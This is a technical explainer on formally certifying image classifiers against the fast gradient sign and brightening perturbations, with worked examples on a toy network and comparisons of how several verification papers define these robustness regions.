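# Certifying image classifiers against the fast gradient sign and brightening attacks

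## The two perturbations and what it means to certify against them

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the numbers 0 to 9 for handwritten digits. A classifier that is very accurate on ordinary test pictures can still misclassify a picture that someone has altered in a way a person would not notice or would think irrelevant. The alteration is called a perturbation, and a picture altered so that the classifier gets it wrong is called an adversarial example. Certifying a classifier against a kind of perturbation means proving that, for a given picture, no perturbation of that kind up to a stated size changes the predicted class.

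*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) presents a program that produces such proofs, and opens with two perturbations. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) makes each pixel lighter or darker by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the classifier's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The brightening attack turns nearly white pixels fully white. The paper illustrates both with MNIST, a collection of 60,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits, white on black. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, an FGSM step of ε = 0.3 alters a picture of a 0 so that an undefended network classifies it as a 9. Brightening with δ = 0.085 changes a picture of an 8 in the 84 pixels with values above 1 − 0.085 = 0.915. On the 256 grey levels of an ordinary image file, the FGSM step shifts pixels by about 76 levels and brightening shifts them by at most 21.

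Certification targets robustness, the property that small changes to the input should not change the output. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can prove that a network recognises cats, because nobody can define mathematically what recognising a cat is. Robustness can be defined mathematically, and Albarghouthi calls it the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. It does not guarantee a correct answer, however. If a network mistakes a clean 8 for a 3, a proof may show that it makes the same mistake for every slightly altered 8, so a certificate is worth having only for a picture that the classifier gets right before any change.

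### Pixels, scores and the margin

A classifier takes a greyscale image as a vector x = (x1, …, xn), with one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Most of this work uses two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so n = 784. CIFAR-10 images are 32 × 32 and in colour, which takes three numbers per pixel, so n = 3,072.

The classifier turns the vector into one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, which keeps their order and so cannot change the prediction. The margin is the score of the class predicted for the original picture minus the highest score among the other classes. The reference class stays the same when the picture changes, so a negative margin means that another class now has a higher score.

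A network with three pixels and two classes, A and B, is small enough to check by hand. Let the picture be x = (0.6, 0.85, 0.9), which Gehr and colleagues use as a numerical example of their own. The network has three internal units. Each takes a weighted sum of pixels and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with 0:

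h1 = ReLU(x2 + x3)

h2 = ReLU(x2 + 0.9·x3)

h3 = ReLU(x2 − x3)

score A = h1

score B = h2 + 0.5·h3

The first pixel does not appear in these formulas, so it has no influence on the scores. For the clean picture, h1 = 0.85 + 0.9 = 1.75 and h2 = 0.85 + 0.81 = 1.66. The difference x2 − x3 is −0.05, so h3 = 0. Class A scores 1.75 and class B scores 1.66, so the network predicts A with a margin of 0.09. The unit h3 stays off while the second pixel is darker than the third, and when it turns on, it adds to the score of B.

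### What the attacker may change

Whether a classifier counts as robust depends on the threat model, which specifies what changes the attacker may make and how large they may be. The limit on their size, written ε or δ, is the perturbation budget. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that work in the field mainly assumes an attacker who knows everything about the network, including its parameters. A proof of robustness holds however much the attacker knows, because it shows that no permitted image changes the class.

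The usual measures of a perturbation's size are norms, which reduce the list of pixel changes to a single number. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any one pixel. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving the example picture to (0.6, 1, 0.75) raises one pixel by 0.15 and lowers another by 0.15, so the change has L∞ size 0.15 and L2 size √(0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21. On real pictures the two norms can differ much more. A shift of 0.3 in all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has L∞ size 0.3 but L2 size 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. An attacker limited to an L∞ size of 0.3 can change every pixel by that much, whereas an attacker limited to an L2 size of 0.3 must either change a few pixels noticeably or change many pixels very slightly.

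A threat model with a budget defines a set of images around the original, called the robustness region. Certifying the classifier means proving that its prediction stays the same throughout this region. For an attacker with L∞ budget ε, the region is the L∞ ball, which contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. With two pixels, this ball is a square. AI2 uses regions with other shapes. Its FGSM region is a straight line of images that starts at the original and runs in the direction of the attack. Its brightening region contains every image in which the nearly white pixels get brighter, each by its own amount, and the rest stay the same.

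### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches the robustness region for an image that the classifier gets wrong, and either finds one or stops without finding one. For the three-pixel network with an L∞ budget of 0.15, a crude search might only darken the third pixel by the full 0.15, since A's score depends on that pixel a little more than B's does. A better search would also brighten the second pixel by 0.15, which increases h3.

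| Image | h1 | h2 | h3 | Score A | Score B | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) | 1.75 | 1.66 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.66 | 0.09 |
| Third pixel darker: (0.6, 0.85, 0.75) | 1.60 | 1.525 | 0.10 | 1.60 | 1.575 | 0.025 |
| Second pixel also brighter: (0.6, 1, 0.75) | 1.75 | 1.675 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.80 | −0.05 |

The image in the last row is misclassified, which proves that the region for this budget is unsafe. Anyone can confirm this by running the network on that image. The crude search found no misclassified image, so someone who stopped there would have wrongly reported that the classifier was robust.

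A certificate is a proof that covers every image in the region, including those never tested. For a budget of 0.02, the proof for the three-pixel network is short. The second pixel cannot rise above 0.87 and the third cannot fall below 0.88, so x2 − x3 is negative everywhere in the ball and h3 is always 0. The margin is then (x2 + x3) − (x2 + 0.9·x3) = 0.1·x3, which is at least 0.088, so the network classifies every image in the ball as A.

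Together the two results show that the nearest image of class B lies more than 0.02 and at most 0.15 away in the L∞ norm. Li and colleagues describe attacks and verification as approaching the same quantity from opposite sides, with attacks overestimating robustness and verification underestimating it. Likewise, across a whole test set, the share of images on which a classifier is robust lies between the share proved robust and the share that survives the best attack so far. If those two shares are far apart, we can't tell from them whether the attacks are too weak or the proofs too crude.

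A robustness region can contain far too many images to test one by one. For the 8 with its 84 bright pixels, Gehr and colleagues count more than 10^1154 possible brightened versions when the computer stores each pixel as a 64-bit number. A verifier, a program that tries to prove that a robustness region contains no misclassified image, therefore has to work with a description of the whole region. Li and colleagues state the task as minimising the original class's score minus another class's score over all images in the region. If the minimum is above zero for every other class, the prediction cannot change. To prove this, the verifier needs only a proven positive lower bound on each minimum, not its exact value.

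### Verified, falsified, unknown

A verifier can return three answers. "Verified" means that it has a proof that the region is safe. "Falsified" means that it has a counterexample, an image in the region that the network assigns to a different class. "Unknown" means that it has neither, because the method was too coarse or time ran out. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) set out the rules of the annual competition for verifiers in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the reported counterexample and accept the "falsified" verdict only if the counterexample is valid.

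The heavy penalty is meant to protect soundness. A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe region safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always answers safe or unsafe. Either property is easy to achieve on its own. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an ordinary attack becomes a complete method if it reports "safe" whenever its search fails, because a safe region contains nothing for the search to find. The crude search in the table would then have declared the ball of radius 0.15 safe. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, works somewhat like this. It samples points from the region, refines the most extreme ones, and can return a verdict of safety that its developer describes as "high-confidence but unsound".

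Verification that is both sound and complete takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues report that complete verification is NP-complete, and the complete methods in their survey have worst-case running times that grow exponentially with network size. Gehr and colleagues gave up completeness for speed in AI2, which is sound but may be imprecise. When AI2 fails to prove a region safe, the region may be unsafe or the method may have been too coarse. Reluplex, the earlier verifier they compared it with, is sound and complete, so given enough time it either proves the property or returns a counterexample.

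Soundness is hard to check from outside. Designers can prove a method sound on paper, but the program can still contain bugs, and a false "safe" goes unnoticed as long as nobody knows of a counterexample. The 2025 competition therefore included SoundnessBench, a set of problems with planted counterexamples that the usual attacks have trouble finding. Every region in it is unsafe, so any proof of safety probably points to a bug. Szász and colleagues stress that even a bug-free program's proofs concern the network as a function of exact real numbers, while the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

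### Where the two perturbations come from

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Researchers already knew of adversarial examples, but finding them required a slow optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough that many tiny input changes, chosen to push the output in the same direction, add up to a large change in the output, and that one gradient calculation is enough to find them. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, their method raised the error rate of a shallow classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger network to 89.4%.

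A quarter of the range from black to white is large for a perturbation described as small. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" justifies it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or no ink, so people can still read the digits without difficulty. For the photograph in its best-known figure, the paper uses ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image file. Whether a budget is modest or enormous can therefore depend on the dataset.

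The brightening attack has a less direct origin. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a testing tool that alters a picture until networks trained for the same job disagree about it, so testers don't have to label pictures by hand. One of the alterations imitates a change of lighting by raising or lowering all pixels by the same amount. In one example, a driving network correctly turns left on a picture of a road but turns right into the guardrail on a slightly darker version. The tool took about a second on average to find an error on an ordinary laptop, but finding none didn't guarantee that none existed. In the later version of *DeepXplore* for Communications of the ACM, the group reports that it has since worked on verification too, using interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of values instead of single numbers.

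Gehr and colleagues expressed both perturbations as regions of images over which a network's robustness can be proved. They name DeepXplore as the inspiration for their brightening region, although theirs only brightens pixels that are already bright. For FGSM, they defined the line of images as a new kind of region and used it to compare networks trained with different defences.

These perturbations are "standard" only within one line of work, the verifiers that used AI2 or its successors as the baseline to improve on. *Optimization and Abstraction* (2019), which introduced a verifier named Charon, adopts brightening regions "following prior work", and *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) refers to "the well-known brightening attack". *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) still uses the test,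 but its version darkens parts of the picture by letting pixels above a threshold take any value in a range that starts at black, so the attack's name alone does not determine the region.

Outside this line of work, the L∞ ball is the more common specification. Li and colleagues organise their survey around attackers with a norm budget because methods against them are well developed. The 2025 competition used L∞ regions for networks including small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with ε = 1/255, and traffic-sign classifiers. According to the proposal for another of its benchmarks, researchers study norm-bounded perturbations more often than the real-world changes that benchmark covers.

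Certifying the whole L∞ ball is also stricter than certifying only the images an attack can produce. An FGSM image with step ε stays within the ball of radius ε, and a brightened image stays within the ball of radius δ, so a proof for the ball also covers the attack's images, but the reverse does not hold. For example, the three-pixel network assigns the image (0.6, 1, 0.75) to B. This image lies in the ball of radius 0.15, but brightening cannot produce it because its third pixel is darker than the original's.

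## Specifying a change of brightness

The brightening attack produces a single image, with every pixel above 1 − δ turned white. The region that Gehr and colleagues certify contains that image, the original and everything in between. For a picture x and a budget δ between 0 and 1, they define it as

S(x, δ) = {x′ : for every pixel i, either 1 − δ ≤ xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ 1, or x′ᵢ = xᵢ}

A pixel whose value xᵢ is at least 1 − δ may take any value from xᵢ to 1, and pixels below 1 − δ keep their values. The pixels vary independently, so the region is a box with a side of length 1 − xᵢ for each pixel i that can change.

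For the example picture (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The first pixel stays at 0.6, the second ranges over [0.85, 1] and the third over [0.9, 1]. The region is a rectangle measuring 0.15 by 0.1. The original picture is at its darkest corner, and the attack's image, (0.6, 1, 1), is at its brightest.

Running the three-pixel network only on the attack's image would be falsely reassuring. Class A scores 2.00 there and class B scores 1.90, so the margin rises from 0.09 to 0.10. At another corner, (0.6, 1, 0.9), only the second pixel has turned white. It is now brighter than the third, so the unit h3 turns on. The scores are then 1.90 and 1.86, and the margin falls to 0.04. A verifier must also account for such partly brightened images.

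### How the region grows with δ

Only pixels that start at 1 − δ or higher may move, so the budget δ determines which pixels can change. It also limits how far they move, because each of these pixels is at most δ away from white. As δ rises, the region grows in jumps, because a pixel gains its whole range as soon as it reaches the threshold. For the example picture, the region contains only the original while δ is below 0.1. At δ = 0.1, the third pixel can take any value from 0.9 to 1. The second pixel becomes free at δ = 0.15, with a range of 0.15, and the first at δ = 0.4. The budgets δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.39 therefore describe the same set of images. An L∞ ball grows smoothly because all pixels can move as soon as ε is above zero, and their ranges widen together.

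Raising δ never removes an image from the region, so a proof at one budget also holds at every smaller one. However, the certified bound depends on the picture as well as the classifier. In the example, a proof at δ = 0.2 also holds for every δ below 0.4, because no more pixels become free until δ reaches 0.4. A photograph taken at dusk may have every pixel value below 0.915, in which case S(x, 0.085) contains only the photograph itself and any classifier passes. Because the same certified bound can cover very different regions for two pictures, it would help if papers reported the number of free pixels alongside δ.

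The definition treats the three colour values of a CIFAR-10 pixel separately. If only the blue values in a pale blue patch of sky are above the threshold, the patch can become bluer within the region but not white. For colour photographs, the region therefore includes some shifts in hue and excludes many changes that a person would call brightening.

The region lies inside the L∞ ball of radius δ. A free pixel satisfies xᵢ ≥ 1 − δ, so it can rise by at most 1 − xᵢ ≤ δ, and the other pixels don't change. A proof for the ball therefore covers the region, and a counterexample in the region is also a counterexample for the ball. A brightening proof does not cover changes that darken pixels or alter dark ones.

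The example picture shows why it is sometimes necessary to verify the brightening region directly. At δ = 0.2 no pixel can rise by more than 0.15, so the region fits inside the ball of radius 0.15. No sound verifier can certify that ball, because it contains the misclassified image (0.6, 1, 0.75). The brightening region excludes this image and may still be safe.

### What the budgets mean in grey levels

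Gehr and colleagues test six values of the budget δ: 0.001, 0.005, 0.025, 0.045, 0.065 and 0.085. Software commonly divides an image file's grey levels, which run from 0 to 255, by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. If this was the only processing the pictures went through, a pixel of grey level k can change only if k ≥ 255 × (1 − δ). The figures in the table come from applying this condition to the six budgets, not from the AI2 paper.

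| δ | Grey levels that can rise | Largest rise, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 0 |
| 0.005 | 254 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 249 to 254 | 6 |
| 0.045 | 244 to 254 | 11 |
| 0.065 | 239 to 254 | 16 |
| 0.085 | 234 to 254 | 21 |

At δ = 0.001 the threshold is 254.745, which only pixels that are already white can meet, so the region contains only the original image. AI2 tests whether every image in the region gets the same label as the original, which must be true here. The evaluation used ten pictures from each dataset at six values of δ, or 60 properties per dataset. By this arithmetic, ten of the 60 give no information about robustness, so an average over all six values would look better than it should.

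The budget of 0.005 is barely more demanding, since it only lets pixels of level 254 rise by one level. A picture with ten such pixels has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 brightened versions in 8-bit form, few enough to run the network on all of them. Verification starts to matter at the larger budgets, where there are too many versions to test individually.

AI2's count of more than 10^1154 brightened versions of the 8 with 84 free pixels assumes 64-bit numbers. If pixels must be whole grey levels, each free pixel can take at most 22 values (234 to 255), so there are at most 22^84 versions, or about 6 × 10^112. That is still too many to enumerate, but it is more than a thousand orders of magnitude below the first count, so nearly all of the images in that count cannot be stored in an 8-bit file.

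A proof over the whole box covers both images whose pixels are exact grey levels and images whose pixels lie between them. If a verifier or an attack finds a misclassified image of the second kind, rounding its pixels may restore the correct class. An attacker has to round when submitting an image file, but not when feeding floating-point numbers straight into the network. A counterexample should therefore be rounded and run again before it is counted against a system that accepts only files.

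### Other tests with the same name

*Optimization and Abstraction* tests the verifier Charon on the same region, but defines it with a threshold τ instead of a budget δ. A pixel can rise to any value up to 1 if xᵢ ≥ τ. The two definitions match when τ = 1 − δ, so raising τ shrinks the region, as lowering δ does. The paper is slightly inconsistent about pixels exactly equal to τ, which can change under the formula but not under the accompanying sentence, where only pixels greater than τ can. With τ = 0.9, this affects the third pixel of the example picture.

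*Certification of Robustness using Intervals*, a tutorial notebook for IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox software library, gives each pixel a lower and an upper limit, which describes AI2's box exactly. The lower limit is the pixel's own value, and the upper limit is 1 if that value is strictly greater than 1 − 0.005. For 8-bit pixels divided by 255, a non-strict comparison would give the same result because no grey level falls exactly on 0.995. The notebook's brightening test only lets pixels of level 254 rise to 255.

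The notebook's fast but coarse interval method certified very few test pictures for an L∞ ball of radius 0.01, so the tutorial moves on to this test, which uses smaller regions that intervals can handle. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but a high certified score on this test would mostly reflect how small the regions are. The notebook also checks against the true labels, whereas AI2 checks against the label the network gave the original picture. A picture that the network misclassified originally can therefore pass AI2's test but not the notebook's.

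The MNIST test in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* is also called a brightening attack, but it is a different kind of test. It uses pixel values from 0 to 255 and has two parameters, d and δ. A pixel with xᵢ ≥ d must take a new value between 0 and δ·xᵢ, and the other pixels stay fixed. The paper uses d = 250, 245 and 240 with δ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015. At d = 250 and δ = 0.01, a white pixel takes a value between 0 and 2.55, which is nearly black. On average, 15 pixels per image are affected at d = 250, 21 at d = 245 and 25 at d = 240.

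This region does not contain the original picture. Since δ is far below 1, the permitted range for a bright pixel ends well below the pixel's original value, and even the mildest setting lowers it by more than 92% of the scale from black to white. The region is a very small box, at most about four grey levels wide in each direction, and far from the original. Changing δ changes the box's width but hardly affects its distance from the original. A proof for this region shows that the network still recognises a digit with its brightest pixels blacked out, which may be worth knowing, but it does not show that the network withstands small changes of brightness.

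The regions for different thresholds aren't nested either. Lowering d from 250 to 245 requires more pixels to be darkened, so the two regions have no image in common if the picture has a pixel value between the two thresholds. A proof at d = 245 therefore implies nothing about d = 250, and for the largest network the ImageStar method verified all 100 pictures at 245 but only 99 at 250. With AI2's regions, a proof at a larger budget also covers any smaller one.

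| Test | Pixels that move | Permitted values | Original included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | xᵢ ≥ 1 − δ | xᵢ to 1 | yes |
| Charon | xᵢ ≥ τ | xᵢ to 1 | yes |
| Toolbox notebook | xᵢ > 1 − 0.005 | xᵢ to 1 | yes |
| ImageStar (MNIST) | xᵢ ≥ d | 0 to δ·xᵢ | no |

With the threshold at 0.8 and δ = 0.01, the ImageStar rule lets the second pixel of the example picture take any value from 0 to 0.0085 and the third any value from 0 to 0.009. The region therefore includes the image (0.6, 0.0085, 0). On that image, class A scores 0.0085 and class B scores 0.01275, so the network fails this test. This failure doesn't determine whether the network passes AI2's test at the same threshold.

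### Moving all pixels together

None of these regions describes what happens when a cloud passes in front of the sun. A change in the light affects the whole picture, dark pixels included, and it affects them in a coordinated way. The simplest model adds one shared number b to every pixel:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + b for every i, with |b| ≤ β

Here β is the perturbation budget. This region is a line segment regardless of the number of pixels, because a single number determines the whole image.

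DeepXplore's lighting constraint is of this type. The tool uses gradient ascent to find pictures on which networks disagree. It repeatedly computes how a small change in each pixel would affect its objective, then changes the picture accordingly. As Pei and colleagues describe it, the lighting constraint makes each step raise or lower all pixels together, depending on the sign of the gradient's average over all pixels. This works because adding a small number t to every pixel changes the objective by about t times the sum of the gradient's entries, and that sum has the same sign as the average. For the three-pixel network, the gradient of the margin at the clean picture is (0, 0, 0.1). Its average is positive, so a search for a lower margin would darken the picture.

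Using only the lighting constraint, DeepXplore started from 2,000 MNIST images and found between 827 and 1,968 inputs that exposed a disagreement, depending on the network tested. The counts for three driving networks ranged from 1,720 to 1,930. These counts can't be converted into a failure rate at a given β, because the constraint fixes the form of the change but not its total size.

Gehr and colleagues call their property stronger than DeepXplore's because each pixel brightens independently. They say this captures cases where only part of a picture gets brighter, for instance because of a shadow. Independent changes can alter the differences between pixels, which a shared shift preserves. The half-brightened image (0.6, 1, 0.9) supports their claim. It reduces the margin to 0.04, while raising all three pixels by 0.1 gives (0.7, 0.95, 1) and a margin of 0.10.

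"Stronger" is too generous if it means that AI2's proof would cover DeepXplore's changes. A shared shift of 0.05 moves the example picture to (0.65, 0.9, 0.95), which is outside S(x, 0.2) because the first pixel has changed. To include upward shifts, δ has to be large enough to let every pixel change. For an MNIST digit with its black background, that means δ = 1, and the region then contains every image in which no pixel is darker than in the original. The region never includes downward shifts. The guardrail crash that DeepXplore found came from a slightly darker picture, so a brightening certificate would not have ruled it out. The shadow example also matches the region only loosely, since a real shadow changes mid-grey pixels along with bright ones.

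In the three-pixel network, a shared shift b leaves the difference between the second and third pixels at −0.05, so h3 stays off. The margin is then 0.1 × (0.9 + b) = 0.09 + 0.1·b as long as the other two units stay on. They do for β = 0.5, so the margin lies between 0.04 and 0.14. This proves that the network withstands any shared shift of up to half the brightness scale, although independent changes of 0.15 can make it misclassify the image.

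Contrast also takes a single number. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey value μ by a factor c:

x′ᵢ = μ + c·(xᵢ − μ) for every i, with |c − 1| ≤ γ

Values of c below 1 move all pixels towards μ and reduce the contrast, while values above 1 spread them out. At c = 0 every picture becomes the same uniform grey. If γ reaches 1, the region around every picture contains this grey image, so no classifier can be robust at that budget on two pictures of different classes. Failure at γ ≥ 1 therefore gives no information about the classifier.

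### A runway classifier in changing light

The most detailed study of these specifications is *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024). It examines a prototype Airbus network, not intended for real use, that recognises objects seen from an aircraft on the ground. The pictures come from video that Airbus recorded on 400 flights. The network has roughly 8,000 ReLU units and classifies a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale picture as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. It is correct on 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures (85.3%).

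Most verifiers accept a separate range for each input and cannot directly express a shift shared by all pixels. Elboher and colleagues solve this without changing the verifier by adding a layer in front of the network, whose inputs are the original pixels plus one extra number b. Every connection has weight 1, so the old input layer receives xᵢ + b. The verifier then gets a fixed value for each pixel and the range [−β, β] for b, which together form an ordinary box. If the pixels also get a range of ±ε, the same construction covers brightness and noise (any change within an L∞ ball) at once.

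For contrast, the new layer's only input is c. With μ = 0.5, the example picture would enter the network as (0.5 + 0.1·c, 0.5 + 0.35·c, 0.5 + 0.4·c), and c = 1 gives the original picture. The picture is now part of the weights, so every picture needs its own modified network. Adding noise would mean multiplying two unknowns, c and the pixel. Verifiers typically support only linear operations between unknowns, so the study tests contrast without noise.

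The experiment tests each correctly classified picture on a grid of 30 combinations, with brightness budgets β from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1 and noise budgets ε from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. A single query to the verifier, a program named Marabou, could run for more than six hours before it timed out. Most combinations need no query, because a network that is robust at one pair of budgets is robust at every smaller pair, and a counterexample at one pair remains a counterexample at every larger pair. The algorithm starts in a corner of the grid and follows the boundary between safe and unsafe combinations, and each answer settles the rest of a row or column. It made 13,231 queries and deduced 59% of the results. With only one budget, a binary search saved 62% of the queries.

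For brightness the study reports on the 1,097 pictures whose analysis finished within 80 hours, and for contrast on all 1,145.

| Budget (β or γ) | Proved robust to brightness | Proved robust to contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,073 (98%) | 1,103 (96%) |
| 0.2 | 1,044 (95%) | 1,065 (93%) |
| 0.3 | 1,013 (92%) | 1,009 (88%) |
| 0.4 | 988 (90%) | 942 (82%) |
| 0.5 | 958 (87%) | 839 (73%) |

Fewer pictures withstand noise than a change of brightness. At ε = 0.05, the smallest noise budget, Marabou proved 235 of the 1,097 pictures robust, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided. Even if all 537 were robust, the total would be 772, compared with the 958 that withstand a brightness shift ten times as large. At ε = 0.1, the proofs drop to 14 and the counterexamples rise to 829.

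Some of this gap follows from the definitions. The ball of radius ε contains every shared shift of up to ε, so no classifier can do better on noise than on brightness at the same budget. The experiment shows that the gap is very large. Elboher and colleagues find the result somewhat reassuring, since engineers can reduce sensor noise but can't control the weather or time of day. But their counterexamples come from a search for the worst pattern of noise, which a real sensor is unlikely to produce by accident. The noise figures therefore measure resistance to an attacker more than they predict how the camera will behave.

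The study also concludes that the classifier is about equally robust to brightness and contrast, but its figures leave some room for doubt. Equal values of β and γ allow different changes to a pixel. β = 0.5 moves every pixel by up to 0.5, while γ = 0.5, with the study's μ of 0.2585, moves a white pixel by up to 0.37 and a black one by up to 0.13. The contrast change is smaller for any single pixel, yet fewer pictures are provably robust to it. One likely reason is that shifting all pixels equally preserves the differences between them, while a loss of contrast shrinks those differences. At γ = 0.9, where the contrast can fall by up to nine tenths, only 241 pictures remain provably robust.

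Another limitation is that the definitions let pixels leave the range from 0 to 1, whereas a camera's pixels saturate at white when a scene is too bright. Raising the example picture by 0.2 gives (0.8, 1.05, 1.1), but a camera would record something like (0.8, 1, 1), which is not a shared shift of the original by any amount. The proof therefore covers impossible images and leaves out real overexposed ones. It may also overstate robustness for large β, because saturation destroys detail that a shift without a cap on pixel values would preserve.

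One repair is to combine the brightness shift with a little noise. A shift of 0.15 with noise of up to 0.05 per pixel already includes (0.8, 1, 1). This needs no layer beyond the one the study already has, but it also allows the noise patterns to which this classifier is so sensitive. The other repair is to build the saturation into the added layer, using the identity min(1, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − z), which any verifier for ReLU networks should be able to process.

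More recent work measures brightness as a percentage. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests networks that steer a car from camera pictures, using ranges of 80% to 120%, 60% to 140%, and 50% to 150% of the original brightness. Multiplying every pixel by the same factor is the contrast formula with μ = 0, so black stays black and the brightest pixels change the most. This imitates stronger light on a scene more closely than adding a constant does. The study drew brightness levels at random from these ranges to generate its datasets, then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the networks' outputs. Because the levels were sampled, a reader cannot tell from the percentages alone which images a proof covers. Each verification reportedly took less than a second, which suggests that running time is not an obstacle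 for networks of this kind.

The three-pixel network always passes this version of the test because it has no constant terms. Multiplying all pixels by a positive factor multiplies both scores by the same factor, so the order of the classes cannot change. The margin is 0.072 at 80% brightness and 0.108 at 120%. Any network without constant terms will pass a test of proportional brightness, so passing is not evidence that the network is well designed.

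### Choosing a specification

The choice depends mostly on who or what is expected to change the picture. If an attacker can change each pixel freely by a small amount, the L∞ ball is the right region, and a brightening proof is not a substitute. If the concern is weather, time of day or exposure, a shared shift or a shared factor fits better, provided that the specification treats saturation as the camera does. For shadows, a specification between these two is needed, such as a separate brightness factor for each part of the picture, which AI2's region does not provide.

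AI2's brightening region is the natural choice for comparing a new verifier with AI2 or Charon, since results already exist for it. A fair comparison needs the same threshold, pixel scale and boundary rule, and should exclude budgets that allow hardly any pixels to change. Results from ImageStar's MNIST test should go in a separate column, regardless of the test's name.

A brightness shift shared by all pixels may not need a verifier. Shifting an 8-bit picture by whole grey levels, up to half the scale in either direction, yields only 255 images, and running the network on each one shows with certainty whether any of them changes the classification. Marabou took 84 seconds on average to prove a picture safe for the same maximum shift. Its proof also covers fractional shifts, which matter if the software adjusts brightness after converting the picture to floating-point numbers. If noise is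 added or pixels brighten independently, there are too many possible images to test individually, so certification requires a proof.

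## Specifying the fast gradient sign attack

Computing a brightening region requires only the picture, but the region for the fast gradient sign method also depends on the classifier. This is because the attack takes its direction from the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.

Write J(x) for the loss on picture x with its correct label, and g = (g1, …, gn) for the gradient at x. If an attacker adds ηᵢ to each pixel i, the new loss is approximately

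J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + g1·η1 + … + gn·ηn

Under an L∞ budget of ε, each ηᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever happens to the other pixels, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. Where gᵢ is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. Where gᵢ is zero the pixel makes no difference and stays as it is. The attacked image is therefore

x′ = x + ε·sign(g)

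where sign turns each entry of the gradient into 1, −1 or 0. The predicted rise in the loss is ε·(|g1| + … + |gn|), or ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Goodfellow and colleagues derive the method in this way and point out that backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies g cheaply. The sign function comes from the L∞ limit. An L2 limit would give a step along g itself, which changes the pixels with the largest gradients the most.

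### The optimal attack on a linear model

Suppose a two-class model has the margin m(x) = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b, with fixed weights w and a constant b. The standard loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), falls as the margin rises, so FGSM subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative one. The new margin is

m(x′) = m(x) − ε·(|w1| + … + |wn|)

No image in the L∞ ball has a lower margin than the attacked image, because each pixel can reduce the margin by at most ε·|wᵢ|. One run of the classifier on the attacked image is therefore enough to determine whether the classification holds across the whole ball. The largest safe budget is m(x) divided by the L1 norm of the weights.

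That norm grows with the number of pixels. If each of the 784 weights for an MNIST picture has magnitude 0.01, the L1 norm is 7.84, and a budget of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.784. Random noise that moves each pixel up or down by 0.1 typically changes the margin by only about 0.028, since most of its effects cancel. (Readers who consult the original paper will find the step written as sign(w), without the ε. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) restates the argument with the ε in place.)

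Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a logistic regression model trained to tell 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of attacked ones at ε = 0.25. Because FGSM is exact for this model, no other attack with the same L∞ budget could have raised the error above 99%.

With more than two classes, FGSM loses this guarantee, even for a linear model. The gradient of the loss combines the directions towards all the rival classes, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single perturbation can't usually align with every class's weights. The ball is still easy to check exactly. It is safe if the margin over each rival class is greater than ε times the L1 norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

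### A guess for a deep network

A ReLU network's scores change linearly with the pixels until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slopes. FGSM uses only the slopes at the original picture. *Mathematical Analysis of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that the attack is guaranteed to be effective against a ReLU network with a softmax output (the step that turns scores into probabilities) if ε is small enough, since the layers before the softmax then behave as one linear function. However, a step that small may not change the class.

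In the three-pixel network, the gradient of the margin at the clean image is (0, 0, 0.1). Its second entry is zero because the second pixel adds equally to both scores while h3 is off. The gradient of the loss points the opposite way, so the FGSM direction is (0, 0, −1). The attack darkens only the third pixel, which gives the image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9 − ε).

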